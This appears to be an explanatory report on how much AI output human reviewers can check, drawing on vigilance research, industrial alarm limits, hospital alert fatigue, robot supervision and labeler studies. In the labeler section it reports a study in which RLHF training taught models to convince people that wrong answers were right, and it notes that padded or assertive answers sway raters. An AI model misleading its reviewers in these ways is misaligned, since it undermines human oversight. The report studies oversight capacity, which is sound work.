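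A strict criterion also benefits the reviewer. With hits at 84% and false alarms at 16%, someone who reads 47 reports a day would wrongly flag about seven of them. The stricter criterion would reduce that to about three, but the reviewer would miss roughly one more fault every seven working days. Colleagues will probably complain about a wrong flag the same afternoon, while the reviewer may never hear about a missed fault.

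### Can planted targets help?

Researchers have tried many ways to help people find rare targets more often, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several, including a forced delay before answering and an eye tracker that showed people which parts of the picture they had not looked at. One approach that worked was to insert a burst of searches in which targets were common and people learned afterwards whether they had been right, but *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that this also increased false alarms.

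Becker and colleagues tested a version that spreads the extra targets through the session. They had 102 students look for a letter T among 11 tilted Ls, and one search in ten contained a T. Adding 50 searches with a known target to 250 ordinary ones helped the students detect more of the real targets without significantly increasing false alarms. The students also took longer to decide that no T was present, about 3.0 seconds compared with 2.8.

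In a follow-up with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often that target appeared among the planted ones. Planting wrong totals in AI reports might therefore help reviewers find wrong totals but do little to help them find invented sources. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image.

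Reviewing planted faults also takes time. If one in six of the example reviewer's reports contained a planted fault, as in Becker and colleagues' experiment, only 39 of the day's 47 reports would be real. The reviewer would then have to catch 84% of faults, up from 70%, to find as many real ones as before.

### Interruptions and switching

Interruptions hinder a reviewer because people quickly lose what they are holding in working memory. A reviewer who is comparing three figures when a message arrives may have to find all three again afterwards. People also tend to be slower and make more mistakes just after switching tasks. If a reviewer receives a message every 20 minutes and needs two minutes each time to get back to where they were, the interruptions take up 24 minutes of a four-hour shift. The example reviewer spends about five minutes on each report, so they would get through nearly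 five fewer of the day's 47. The two minutes are illustrative, and the loss would be larger for material with many interacting elements.

Approving an agent's actions one by one makes the job a series of interruptions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the approver has to keep track of the agent's goal, plan, past actions and current state. They also argue that people do not easily switch from quick, habitual judgements to careful reasoning mid-task. A dangerous request that looks like the previous 20 is therefore likely to get the same quick glance. Their position paper draws on other people's research and does not measure how often this happens.

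Some interruptions help. Klein and Feltmate describe an experiment in which a 30-second break every five minutes greatly reduced the decline in detection. Mackworth's participants improved sharply after a telephone message encouraged them to try harder, although according to Shalev, waiting for the call had made them worse overall. A pause between two reports probably does a reviewer little harm, since there is nothing to hold in mind, but a message halfway through a calculation probably does more.

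### Trusting a system that is usually right

People also check less when they trust the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it. A closely related problem is complacency, where people monitor a machine too little because it normally works.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on both problems. They found that complacency occurs when people's manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not overcome it.

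Complacency therefore depends partly on how people divide their time. If 98% of an agent's reports are sound, a reviewer with a full inbox will naturally give the inbox more attention. Taking away some of the reviewer's other duties may work better than reminding them to be careful. Hiring a more experienced reviewer would solve only part of the problem. Experts can hold more of a complicated report in mind, but they also become complacent, and they miss rare targets much as novices do.

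The order in which reviewers see information also affects their judgment. Mitchell and colleagues note that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before making their own. A reviewer could reduce this effect by reading the evidence first and the agent's recommendation last, if the report's layout allows it.

### Planning a four-hour shift

The example reviewer catches 70% of the faults in the reports they read, however long they have been working. If the rate dropped to 60% after the first half hour, a slightly larger fall than the 10% in Mackworth's experiment, the reviewer would catch 0.58 faults a day instead of 0.66.

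Taking a half-hour break after each half hour of reading would reduce the number of faults caught. Even if each break restored the reviewer completely, the reviewer would read half as many reports and catch 0.33 faults a day. A break after each half hour would help only if it lasted less than about four minutes and still restored the reviewer fully. It would be better to split the four hours of reading into half-hour sessions with other work in between. The reviewer would then keep the full reading time and might catch close to 0.66 faults a day again, as long as the other work was restful enough and each session started with a new report.

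The low share of faults also affects how an organisation should test its reviewers. If Wolfe and colleagues' results with pictures also hold for reports, a reviewer who catches 93% of the faults in a test where half the reports are faulty might catch only 70% at work. A realistic test needs faults to be about as rare as they are on the job, which makes it slow. If 2% of reports are faulty, a reviewer has to read 1,000 reports to see 20 faulty ones, which would take about 21 working days in the example.

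A reviewer's capacity can also change from hour to hour for reasons outside the review. Conklin and colleagues criticise systems that send the riskiest items to a person and assume that person's capacity is constant. They propose that a submarine's computers estimate how busy a crew member is from the vessel's depth, its manoeuvres and the number of ships nearby, and hold back low-value alerts when that person is busy. They have not yet tested whether these signals predict how well people review. An office could start more simply by comparing how many faults its reviewers find in the first and last hours of a shift.

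## What do control rooms, hospitals and robot teams show about alert rates?

Chemical plants, hospitals and drone operators faced too many signals for too few people long before AI agents existed. Plants limit the number of alarms per operator, hospitals record how often doctors dismiss warnings, and robotics researchers estimate how many machines one person can keep working. Some of what they learned applies to reviewing AI output, although an operator can often deal with an alarm in seconds and an AI report takes minutes to read.

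### Alarm limits in industry

A control room operator may be responsible for hundreds of pressures, temperatures and flows, and alarms show which ones need action. *Alarm Monitoring, Assessment, and Audit* (2022), from the International Society of Automation (ISA), defines an alarm as an audible or visible sign of a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. ISA publishes the US alarm standard, ISA 18.2. The British equivalent is EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association.

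Both set their limits per operator, with a target average of about one alarm every ten minutes during normal operation. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), which combines the two sets of figures, rates two alarms every ten minutes as sub-optimal and anything above that as poor. The reasoning is that an operator needs about ten minutes, on average, to assess a problem, correct it and see the reading recover.

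When something goes wrong, a higher rate is acceptable for a short time. An alarm flood begins when an operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. Operators should be in a flood less than 1% of the time, or about seven hours a month. The guidance also recommends that about 5% of alarms have high priority, 15% medium and 80% low, because a high-priority label doesn't help an operator decide what to handle first if half the alarms have one.

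Many plants have far exceeded these limits. The table shows figures from the Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011), with daily averages converted to ten-minute rates.

| | EEMUA target | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 1,200 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Average per ten minutes | 1 | 8 | 10 | 14 |
| Peak in ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |

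Other measured alarm rates are lower. Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?* cites a study of 37 operator consoles that averaged 2.3 alarms every ten minutes in normal operation, a little over twice the target.

### The flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. Liquid built up in one unit because a valve was shut, but the control system showed the valve as open, and operators kept the unit running. More than four hours after the storm, a pipe failed, and about 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

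In its full report, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds. Two operators were on duty. Even if they split the alarms evenly, each had about 125 per ten minutes, more than 12 times the rate that now counts as a flood.

Fewer alarms alone might not have prevented the accident. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also lists poor maintenance, a modification that nobody had properly assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control screens gave no overview of the process. An operator who could see how much liquid was entering and leaving the unit might have found the blockage without reading every alarm.

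### Testing the limits

The limits rest on fairly little evidence. *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (Atkinson, 2015) traces EEMUA 191 to a 1997 report by Bransby and Jenkinson for HSE. In Automation World's *Consortium Reports New Findings on Alarm Rates* (2010), the human factors engineer David Strobhar says that EEMUA's rate limits came mostly from consensus estimates, and that ISA essentially reused them.

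Strobhar belongs to a consortium of plant operators and equipment makers that paid for experiments to test limits on alarm rates. In the first, *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* (Uhack, 2010), 39 volunteers ran a simulated pipeline at different alarm rates. They responded about as quickly at ten alarms in ten minutes as at one, but did much worse at 20. Grouping the alarms by priority, instead of listing them in order of arrival, improved performance at the highest rate by about 40%, according to Automation World.

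The volunteers were students and each rate lasted only ten minutes, so a second experiment used 25 working pipeline and refinery operators in one-hour sessions. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* describes testing them at 15, 20, 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. The operators spent an average of 19 seconds on each alarm at the lowest rate and almost 26 seconds at the highest. At the highest rate, a new alarm arrived every 20 seconds, so an operator who needed 26 seconds for each could clear only about 23 of the 30 in ten minutes. A backlog developed, mainly of low-priority alarms. Grouping alarms by priority helped the operators less than it had helped the students.

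Chemical Processing concludes that the official limits are conservative, which seems right for an operator who only answers alarms. Real operators also adjust equipment, talk to colleagues and keep records, and the experiments left out most of that work. Chemical Engineering's *Facts at your Fingertips* accepts ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods and if the alarms are simple.

The experiments also show why an average response time can hide a problem. When alarms came faster, the professionals dealt with high- and medium-priority ones about equally quickly by spending less time on low-priority ones. This works well if the priorities are right, but a serious alarm that an engineer has labelled as low priority may wait in the backlog when alarms are coming quickly.

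Operators can disagree widely about which alarms are useful. EEMUA recommends a questionnaire that sorts alarms into five categories, from those that need action to those that are a nuisance. Atkinson had trained operators use it on identical alarms in a simulator, 13 of them in one scenario and six in another. Their agreement was 0.18 and 0.20 on a scale where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.8 for serious decisions. A company that asks its reviewers which AI requests were worth their time should therefore ask several people about the same requests before it removes any.

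### Warnings that doctors dismiss

Hospital software warns doctors about problems such as two drugs that interact badly and reminds them of overdue vaccinations or tests. Doctors override, or dismiss, most drug warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites override rates of 49% to 96%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts.

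Doctors who override an alert may still follow its advice. In Medina, the most common reason they gave for overriding was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), followed by adjusting the dose as recommended (27%), though some may have picked whichever reason closed the window fastest. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* reports that doctors in intensive care override about 90% of alerts, and that 84% of those overrides are apparently appropriate. At those rates, doctors would accept about ten of every 100 alerts and wrongly override about 14.

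To find out what makes people dismiss alerts, Ancker and colleagues analysed 1.3 million reminders and 326,000 drug alerts received by 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York over three and a half years. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder for each additional reminder they received per visit. Acceptance fell by another 10% for each five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

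If the 30% figure held within a single visit, adding reminders would eventually reduce the number accepted. Two reminders would lead to 1.4 times as many acceptances as one, and three to 1.47 times as many, but four to only 1.37 times as many. This is a rough guide, because Ancker and colleagues compared clinicians with one another and did not experimentally vary how many reminders each received. Clinicians who got more reminders may have differed in ways the analysis missed.

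Repeating an alert that clinicians had already overridden achieved little. They overrode 88% of repeated reminders if they had overridden the first one, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%. An agent that repeats a refused permission request without adding new information would probably also waste its reviewer's time.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference, and newly introduced reminders didn't steadily lose their effect. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination clearly peaked early, probably because patients seen later were more likely to have already had the vaccine elsewhere. However, Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trial recruitment fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Familiarity may reduce responses to some alerts, but it can't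 explain why the New York clinicians dismissed so many.

The timing of alerts also matters. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else. One wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. An AI agent could similarly combine related results if none is urgent.

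### What happened when hospitals showed only high-risk alerts?

*The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of a narrower set of drug warnings in nine Dutch intensive care units. The system warned doctors only about drug combinations considered high-risk. The units switched to it one after another in random order, and the trial compared patients treated before and after the switch.

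Among 9,887 patients, high-risk combinations fell from an average of 35.6 per 1,000 drug administrations before the change to 26.2 after it. After adjusting for differences between patients and units, Bakker and colleagues estimated a 12% reduction (95% confidence interval 5% to 18%). This is good evidence that the new alerts changed how doctors prescribed. It is weaker evidence that removing low-value alerts caused the change, because four of the nine units had not used interaction alerts before, so the trial added warnings there.

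The main outcome was how often patients received risky drug combinations, not how often they were harmed. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients* also reports that patients had shorter stays in intensive care and that staff properly monitored more of the remaining risky combinations. Both results are encouraging, but neither shows how many injuries the new system prevented.

Removing irrelevant alerts doesn't guarantee that people will follow the rest. In a study Ancker and colleagues cite, pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86% after a hospital retired irrelevant drug alerts. Making all the remaining alerts less intrusive could also lead people to respond to fewer of them. *Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians responded much more to alerts that interrupted them than to those that didn't. Postponing an interrupting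 alert saved them no time over completing it, partly because the alert came back later. A designer who wants reviewers to notice a dangerous action may still have to interrupt them, and should save interruptions for such cases.

### How many robots can one person supervise?

Robotics researchers call the number of robots that one person can operate "fan-out". Two times determine it. Neglect time is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time is how long the person needs to deal with it before it can work alone again. The basic formula, which Dan Olsen, Michael Goodrich and their colleagues at Brigham Young University helped to develop, is:

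fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

While one robot works alone, the operator can attend to others. Dividing the time a robot can work alone by the time it needs attention gives the number of others, and adding 1 counts the first robot. If an AI agent can run for 20 minutes unattended and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can supervise 20 ÷ 5 + 1 = 5 agents. That person spends five minutes on each agent and returns to the first after 25 minutes, when it needs attention again.

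The agents described earlier take 44 minutes per task. For them, the formula gives nine agents per person if each review takes five minutes, and five agents if each takes 9.6 minutes.

The schedule with five agents works only if every agent needs help exactly on time and the reviewer never takes a break. If agents still run for an average of 20 minutes and need an average of five minutes' attention, but both times vary randomly, a standard queueing model that assumes exponentially distributed times gives an average wait of 6.2 minutes for the reviewer's attention. On average, one of the five agents is waiting at any moment, even though the reviewer is idle 20% of the time. With four agents, the average wait is still four minutes.

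People also lose situation awareness, which means knowing what each machine is doing, what that means and what is likely to happen next. A reviewer who returns to an agent after 20 minutes with four others may need time to remember its task. If that takes three minutes, each interaction lasts eight minutes instead of five, and fan-out falls from 5 to 3.5. The reviewer may also fail to notice that an agent needs help, which could leave it waiting much longer.

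Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, used experiments with simulated drones to estimate how much waiting time reduces the number of drones one operator can control. They counted the time a drone waits while its operator gets reoriented, deals with other drones, or hasn't realised that it needs attention. Including these waits reduced the predicted number of drones per operator by up to 67%, and lost situation awareness was the largest cause. In a highly automated system, where operators mainly had to step in when they disagreed with the software's plan, the reduction was still 36%.

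A 36% reduction would cut the five agents to about three, and a 67% reduction would cut them to fewer than two. These figures show how much the simple formula can overestimate, but they shouldn't be used as staffing levels because AI agents aren't drones. An agent waiting for approval loses only time, while a drone waiting in the air uses fuel and may miss its target.

One person can supervise far more machines by giving instructions to groups. In US military field exercises that Julie Adams and colleagues studied, a single commander directed a swarm of more than 100 ground and aerial robots. The commander gave the swarm general tactics and did not check each robot's decisions. A reviewer could similarly direct 100 AI agents, for example by telling them all to stop using a certain database, without being able to vouch for what any one of them had written.

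### Security teams and agent dashboards

Security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's computers for signs of attack, already receive more machine-generated alerts than they can investigate. Conklin and colleagues cite a 2023 report by the security company Vectra AI, in which teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, could not act on 67% of them and considered 83% to be false positives.

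A daily total of 4,484 alerts is about 31 every ten minutes. At the industrial target of one alert per person every ten minutes, a team would need 31 analysts on duty around the clock. If the alerts that teams ignore are as likely to be genuine as the rest, about 500 genuine alerts a day get no response. In practice, analysts learn which kinds of alert usually have a harmless local explanation and ignore those. This is sensible, but it means they can miss an attack that triggers the same kind of alert. Vectra AI sells software for detecting attacks, so it has an interest in making the problem look large.

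Conklin and colleagues describe the same habit on a submarine, where a sailor monitors a security display for nearly a thousand connected devices. An alert about an attacker's hidden software may appear in the same list as one about outdated printer firmware. The crew can't fix some of the problems at sea, and other alerts will never clear because they come from the way the system was installed. Industrial guidance treats such permanent alarms as a fault in the alarm system itself. ISA's target is fewer than five stale alarms, which are alarms that stay active for an extended period, such as 24 hours.

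The dashboard that Conklin and colleagues propose would hold back low-value alerts while the sailor is busy. It would also choose how much of an AI system's reasoning the sailor reviews. It could log a case automatically, show only the riskiest step, ask for a full review or send the case to a team on shore. The dashboard would use the length of the reasoning to help estimate review time. It would also keep every case it handled automatically for later audit, and sometimes require a human review anyway to keep people in practice. The proposal is useful because it accounts for the time each review takes instead of treating all alerts as equal, but it is untested.

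Conklin and colleagues cite a long-term study in a working security centre, where analysts used language models to gather context and make sense of alerts, but seldom to reach a final verdict. The study recommends showing analysts evidence instead of recommendations. A dashboard for AI agents might therefore display the files an agent changed and the tests it ran more prominently than its statement that the task succeeded.

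### How far does the comparison carry?

Responding to an alarm is a different task from reviewing an AI report. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* advises plants to give operators enough time to carry out a defined response before the situation gets worse. An operator who gets a high-pressure alarm knows that the pressure is too high and can usually follow a procedure. A reviewer who opens an AI report first has to find out whether anything is wrong with it, and in the running example 98% of reports have nothing seriously wrong with them.

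The industrial limits for alarms therefore can't be applied unchanged to reports. If the 200 reports in the example arrived evenly over the four-hour shift, the reviewer would receive 8.3 every ten minutes. That is below the threshold for an alarm flood, but reading them would take about 42 minutes. A professional who spends 26 seconds on each alarm can deal with ten in less than four and a half minutes.

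The normal target of one item every ten minutes fits better, though largely by coincidence. It would give the reviewer 24 reports in four hours, close to the 25 they could finish at 9.6 minutes each. But an operator spends some of those ten minutes waiting for the plant to recover, and twice as many reports of half the length might suit a reviewer just as well.

A limit on minutes of review would suit AI output better than a limit on the number of items. An organisation could estimate the review time by multiplying the number of items of each kind by the average time a careful review takes. Requests for permission would need their own estimate. They look much like alarms, but ten of them would take more than 11 minutes, using the earlier assumption of eight seconds to read each request and a minute to check it.

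Waiting also affects alarms and reports differently. A tank may keep filling while its alarm goes unanswered. A report can wait overnight without harm, as long as nobody acts on it before the reviewer reads it. If the agent continues without waiting for the review, a report about what it is doing becomes more like an alarm, and the reviewer needs to see it while there is still time to intervene.

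## How much can people who label AI output review in an hour?

AI companies pay many people to read and judge what their models write. These people, called labelers, annotators or raters, do much the same job as the example reviewer, and researchers often record how long each judgment takes. Developers use the judgments to test and train models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), labelers choose the best of two or more answers, and the developer trains the model to write answers that people would choose. If labelers often overlook a certain kind of fault, the model may learn to produce more of it.

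### What labelers do

In a comparison, the labeler reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 51 lawyers compare AI-written legal work, such as a closing checklist for a share purchase. The lawyers also graded single answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that award points for good features and deduct them for errors.

Writing the rubric can take much longer than using it. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (科技迷M, 2026) describes a project at the data company Mercor where several hundred people wrote example questions, ideal answers and detailed grading criteria. Each task took hours, and other workers then reviewed the result.

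Labelers may also mark the exact words that are wrong, as crowdworkers did for *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025). Labelers for *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) picked the better of two long answers and highlighted the passages they liked and disliked.

Moderators look for harmful or unsafe content. The Guardian's *How Thousands of Overworked, Underpaid Humans Train Google's AI to Seem Smart* (2025) describes contractors who both rate and moderate the output of Google's AI. Some labelers read real conversations, including sensitive personal ones. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to help improve OpenAI's models.

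### How long each judgment takes

Reviewing one item takes anywhere from seconds to more than an hour. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* (2020), workers judged how pairs of short texts relate. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 people judged how helpful or harmless a chatbot's answers were. At the long end, professionals in *GDPval* (2025) compared finished pieces of work from their own occupations, using the files needed to judge them.

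| Task | Time per item | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Judge a pair of short texts | 10–13 seconds | 270–360 |
| Judge a chatbot's answers (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | 57 seconds | 63 |
| Compare two legal answers | 1.9 minutes | 31 |
| Mark errors in a generated text | 2.2 minutes | 28 |
| Grade a legal answer against a rubric | 4.7 minutes | 13 |
| Compare two long answers | 7.0 minutes | 9 |
| Compare them and highlight passages | 7.6 minutes | 8 |
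| Compare professional work (*GDPval*) | Over an hour | Less than 1 |

Some of these figures are medians and others are averages, and a few make the work look faster than it is. *PERSONAJUDGE* left out pauses of more than 30 seconds, which may have removed some silent reading as well as breaks. The lawyers compared the same three answers in three different pairs, so by the second comparison they had already seen at least one of the answers. A set of three comparisons took them roughly six minutes, and grading three answers took about 14 minutes.

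Even six minutes seems short for the amount of text, so many of the lawyers probably skimmed. In half of the comparisons, one answer was at least 595 words longer than the other, and reading just the extra words would take two and a half minutes.

Explaining a judgment can take far longer than making it. The people in *PERSONAJUDGE* needed about five more minutes per item to talk through their reasons. But highlighting passages added only 36 seconds to the seven-minute comparison, perhaps because the labelers had already found those passages while deciding. An organisation that wants to know why its reviewers rejected a report could ask them to highlight the problem, which would take much less time than a full explanation.

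### What companies expect

Company time limits vary just as widely. According to the Guardian, one contractor had to complete dozens of rating and moderation tasks a day in ten minutes each, which allows 48 in eight hours without a break. casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (2025) quotes a passage of the article in which another rater's limit fell from 30 minutes per task to 15 after six months. In those 15 minutes, the rater had to read, fact-check and rate responses of about 500 words each. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* summarises an earlier Bloomberg investigation, which found that raters of Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes.

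Shortening a time limit mostly reduces the time raters have for checking. Two 500-word responses take 4.2 minutes to read, so a 30-minute limit leaves nearly 26 minutes for checking facts and deciding on a rating, and a 15-minute limit leaves just under 11. A rater with three minutes could not finish reading both.

### One comparison, step by step

Suppose a labeler compares two 400-word answers to a 100-word prompt. Reading these 900 words at 238 wpm takes 3.8 minutes, so the labeler can do at most 16 comparisons an hour, or 127 in an eight-hour day, even without checking anything. If checking takes three minutes and deciding takes one, as in the earlier estimate for reports, each comparison takes 7.8 minutes and the labeler completes fewer than eight an hour. This estimate seems realistic for demanding material, since labelers spent seven minutes comparing two long answers.

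In practice, labelers work at very different speeds, even on the same texts. For *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories and answered six questions about each pair. Each story had 400 to 600 words, so reading a pair at 238 wpm would take 3.4 to 5 minutes. The slowest student took a median of seven minutes per pair, and the fastest took 1.8. Reading even the shortest pairs in 1.8 minutes would require reading at 444 wpm, which is about skimming speed.

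An employer who wanted the highest output would choose the fastest student. The researchers could not say whether that student's judgments were worse, because the question of which story is deeper has no correct answer. Removing any one student from the results changed the overall preference by only two to four percentage points.

### How often do labelers agree?

When there is no known correct answer, researchers usually measure how often labelers agree. Two people who choose between two answers at random agree half the time. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, in 2022, its labelers agreed about 73% of the time. The professionals in *GDPval* agreed 71% of the time, despite spending over an hour on each comparison. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) found 59% agreement among crowdworkers comparing chatbot answers, and the students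 who compared stories agreed 54% of the time.

If one answer really is better, and each labeler independently picks it with probability p, then:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% implies that each labeler is right about 84% of the time, and agreement of 59% implies 71%. The lawyers' results fit the formula well. Yang and colleagues had told a model to write each answer at one of three quality levels, so they knew which answer should be better. Two lawyers comparing answers from the same two levels agreed 55% of the time, which implies an accuracy of 66%. They chose the answer from the higher level 67% of the time.

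The formula can mislead when labelers share a bias, since they may agree and all be wrong. It also treats differences in taste as mistakes, which makes little sense for short stories.

People don't always agree with themselves either. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Choices they had first marked as "slightly better" were particularly unreliable, so the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. An organisation could ask reviewers how sure they are and get second opinions on the cases they're unsure about.

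### Longer answers and confident wording

de Langis and colleagues recorded which parts of an answer labelers read. They blurred the text so that people had to move a mouse over it to reveal the words. Each item, with its prompt and two answers, averaged 356 words. Labelers rarely skipped words near the beginning of an answer but skipped more and more towards the end, especially in the answer they went on to reject. An AI that puts an important warning in its last paragraph may find that nobody reads it.

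Skipping did not clearly reduce agreement, perhaps because labelers can often recognise a bad answer from its first few lines. De Langis and colleagues still suggest asking labelers comprehension questions about the later parts of an answer, in case they miss something relevant there.

Length can also influence which answer people prefer. In *JudgmentBench*, the better answer was nearly always longer. To separate length from quality, Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker answers to be longer than the excellent ones. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of the new pairs. They had chosen the excellent answer in 70% of the original pairs, but chose it in only 44% of the new ones, where it was shorter. Some of the longer rewrites may have been more useful, so this doesn't prove that length alone swayed the lawyers. But padding may help a weak answer win approval, as well as taking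 up more of the labeler's time.

Confident wording seems to have a similar effect. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking and colleagues asked people to look for errors in model answers that varied in assertiveness. The participants noticed fewer factual errors in the assertive answers. Later results from *JudgmentBench* also suggest that presentation affects judgment. Features such as length, sentence length and the number of headings predicted the lawyers' choices moderately well without any information about the legal content.

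### Time limits, difficulty and fatigue

Training on human judgments can make errors harder for people to notice. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people between three and ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After this kind of training (RLHF), the model was no better at the tasks but was better at convincing people it was right. The rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1% on questions about long texts and by 18.3% on programming problems. The study compared models, not time limits, so it doesn't show how much a longer limit would have helped.

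Labelers sometimes judge better when they take more time. The lawyers picked the higher-quality answer in 71% of their slower comparisons and 65% of their quicker ones. But in the mouse-tracking experiment, labelers who disagreed read slightly more slowly than those who agreed. Labelers may take longer because they are being careful or because the choice is hard. Those who agreed reread an answer more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two answers more often.

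Harder choices also reduce agreement. The students judging closely matched stories scored 0.07 on a scale like the one for the operators' alarm ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. In an earlier study that used the same criteria on stories that differed much more in quality, readers scored about 0.72. Even lawyers with at least 20 years in practice often missed the intended better answer. They chose it 56% of the time, compared with 74% for those with four to seven years, though the most experienced group had only seven lawyers.

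There is some evidence that labelers become less careful as a project goes on. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) tracked three people across batches and counted how often they gave the same label several times in a row. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9, and two of the three had many more runs of at least five in the later batches. Agreement fell most steeply in those batches. This is weak evidence because it comes from only three people, but an employer could easily check a reviewer's approvals for the same pattern.

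### Known-answer items and repeated labels

A common way to check labelers is to include items with known answers. *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference* used examples that all earlier labelers had agreed on. For two of its three datasets, 40% of workers failed the entry test, and the researchers later blocked 14% for doing badly on more of these examples. Such tests catch people who are guessing or have misunderstood the job. But the answers are obvious to a careful person, so passing doesn't show that someone can spot a subtle fault.

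Several people can also label the same item. If each lawyer chooses correctly 67% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three is right 74% of the time and a majority vote of five 79%. In the 900-word comparison, having three people label each pair would reduce the maximum from 16 pairs per hour of work to about five. Yang and colleagues pooled 11 to 23 judgments for each pair of quality levels in each task, and ranked the best level above the worst in 97% of tasks. Adding people doesn't correct a bias that most of them share, such as a preference for longer answers.

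### Time floors and pay

A minimum completion time rejects work finished implausibly fast. *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives* (2020) set a minimum of 3.5 minutes for a task that took a median of 15.2 minutes. It excluded 53 of 3,463 submissions for speed and 359 for wrong answers to control questions. A higher minimum would catch more careless work but also reject some fast readers, and anyone can get past a minimum by leaving the page open.

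Paying people per item rewards skimming unless the employer also checks quality. de Langis and colleagues paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons, which together contained 3,000 to 3,500 words. Someone who read every word at 238 wpm would earn about $13 an hour, not counting time spent on the tutorial or on deciding. Someone who read half the words could earn nearly twice as much.

Hourly pay removes this direct incentive, but a strict timer can bring it back. Google's US raters earned $16 to $21 an hour, according to Futurism's *AI Grunt Work*, and still faced shrinking time limits. Experts cost much more. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters offered a civil rights attorney $400 an hour. At that rate and the speeds in *JudgmentBench*, each comparison would cost about $13 and each rubric score about $32, so an employer has a strong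 reason to ask for faster work.

High pay doesn't guarantee good work if nobody checks it. Futurism also describes leaked documents about a project that the data company Scale AI ran for Google in 2023 and 2024. Supposed experts submitted gibberish and text written by ChatGPT, and often got paid anyway.

### Labelers who use AI

Labelers can also pass the work to an AI without telling anyone. *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for doing this. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written responses from crowdworkers, and 44 had seen responses that they believed an AI had written. Of those 44, 28 mentioned unusually fast completion as a sign. The true number may be higher, since the researchers could report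 only what they noticed. AI use is probably even harder to detect when a labeler only clicks on the better answer, because there is no writing style to examine.

Many of the researchers had warned workers not to use AI, and some had disabled copying and pasting. Velutharambath and colleagues note that such measures can reduce AI use but not eliminate it, and that a warning might give some people the idea of using AI.

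Employers can instead provide AI help openly. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), people checked labels that a model had already assigned, and the whole process took 24 hours instead of an estimated 69. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), suggested labels reduced the average time to label a video from 190 to 146 seconds. The second result is more convincing because the researchers timed people with and without help.

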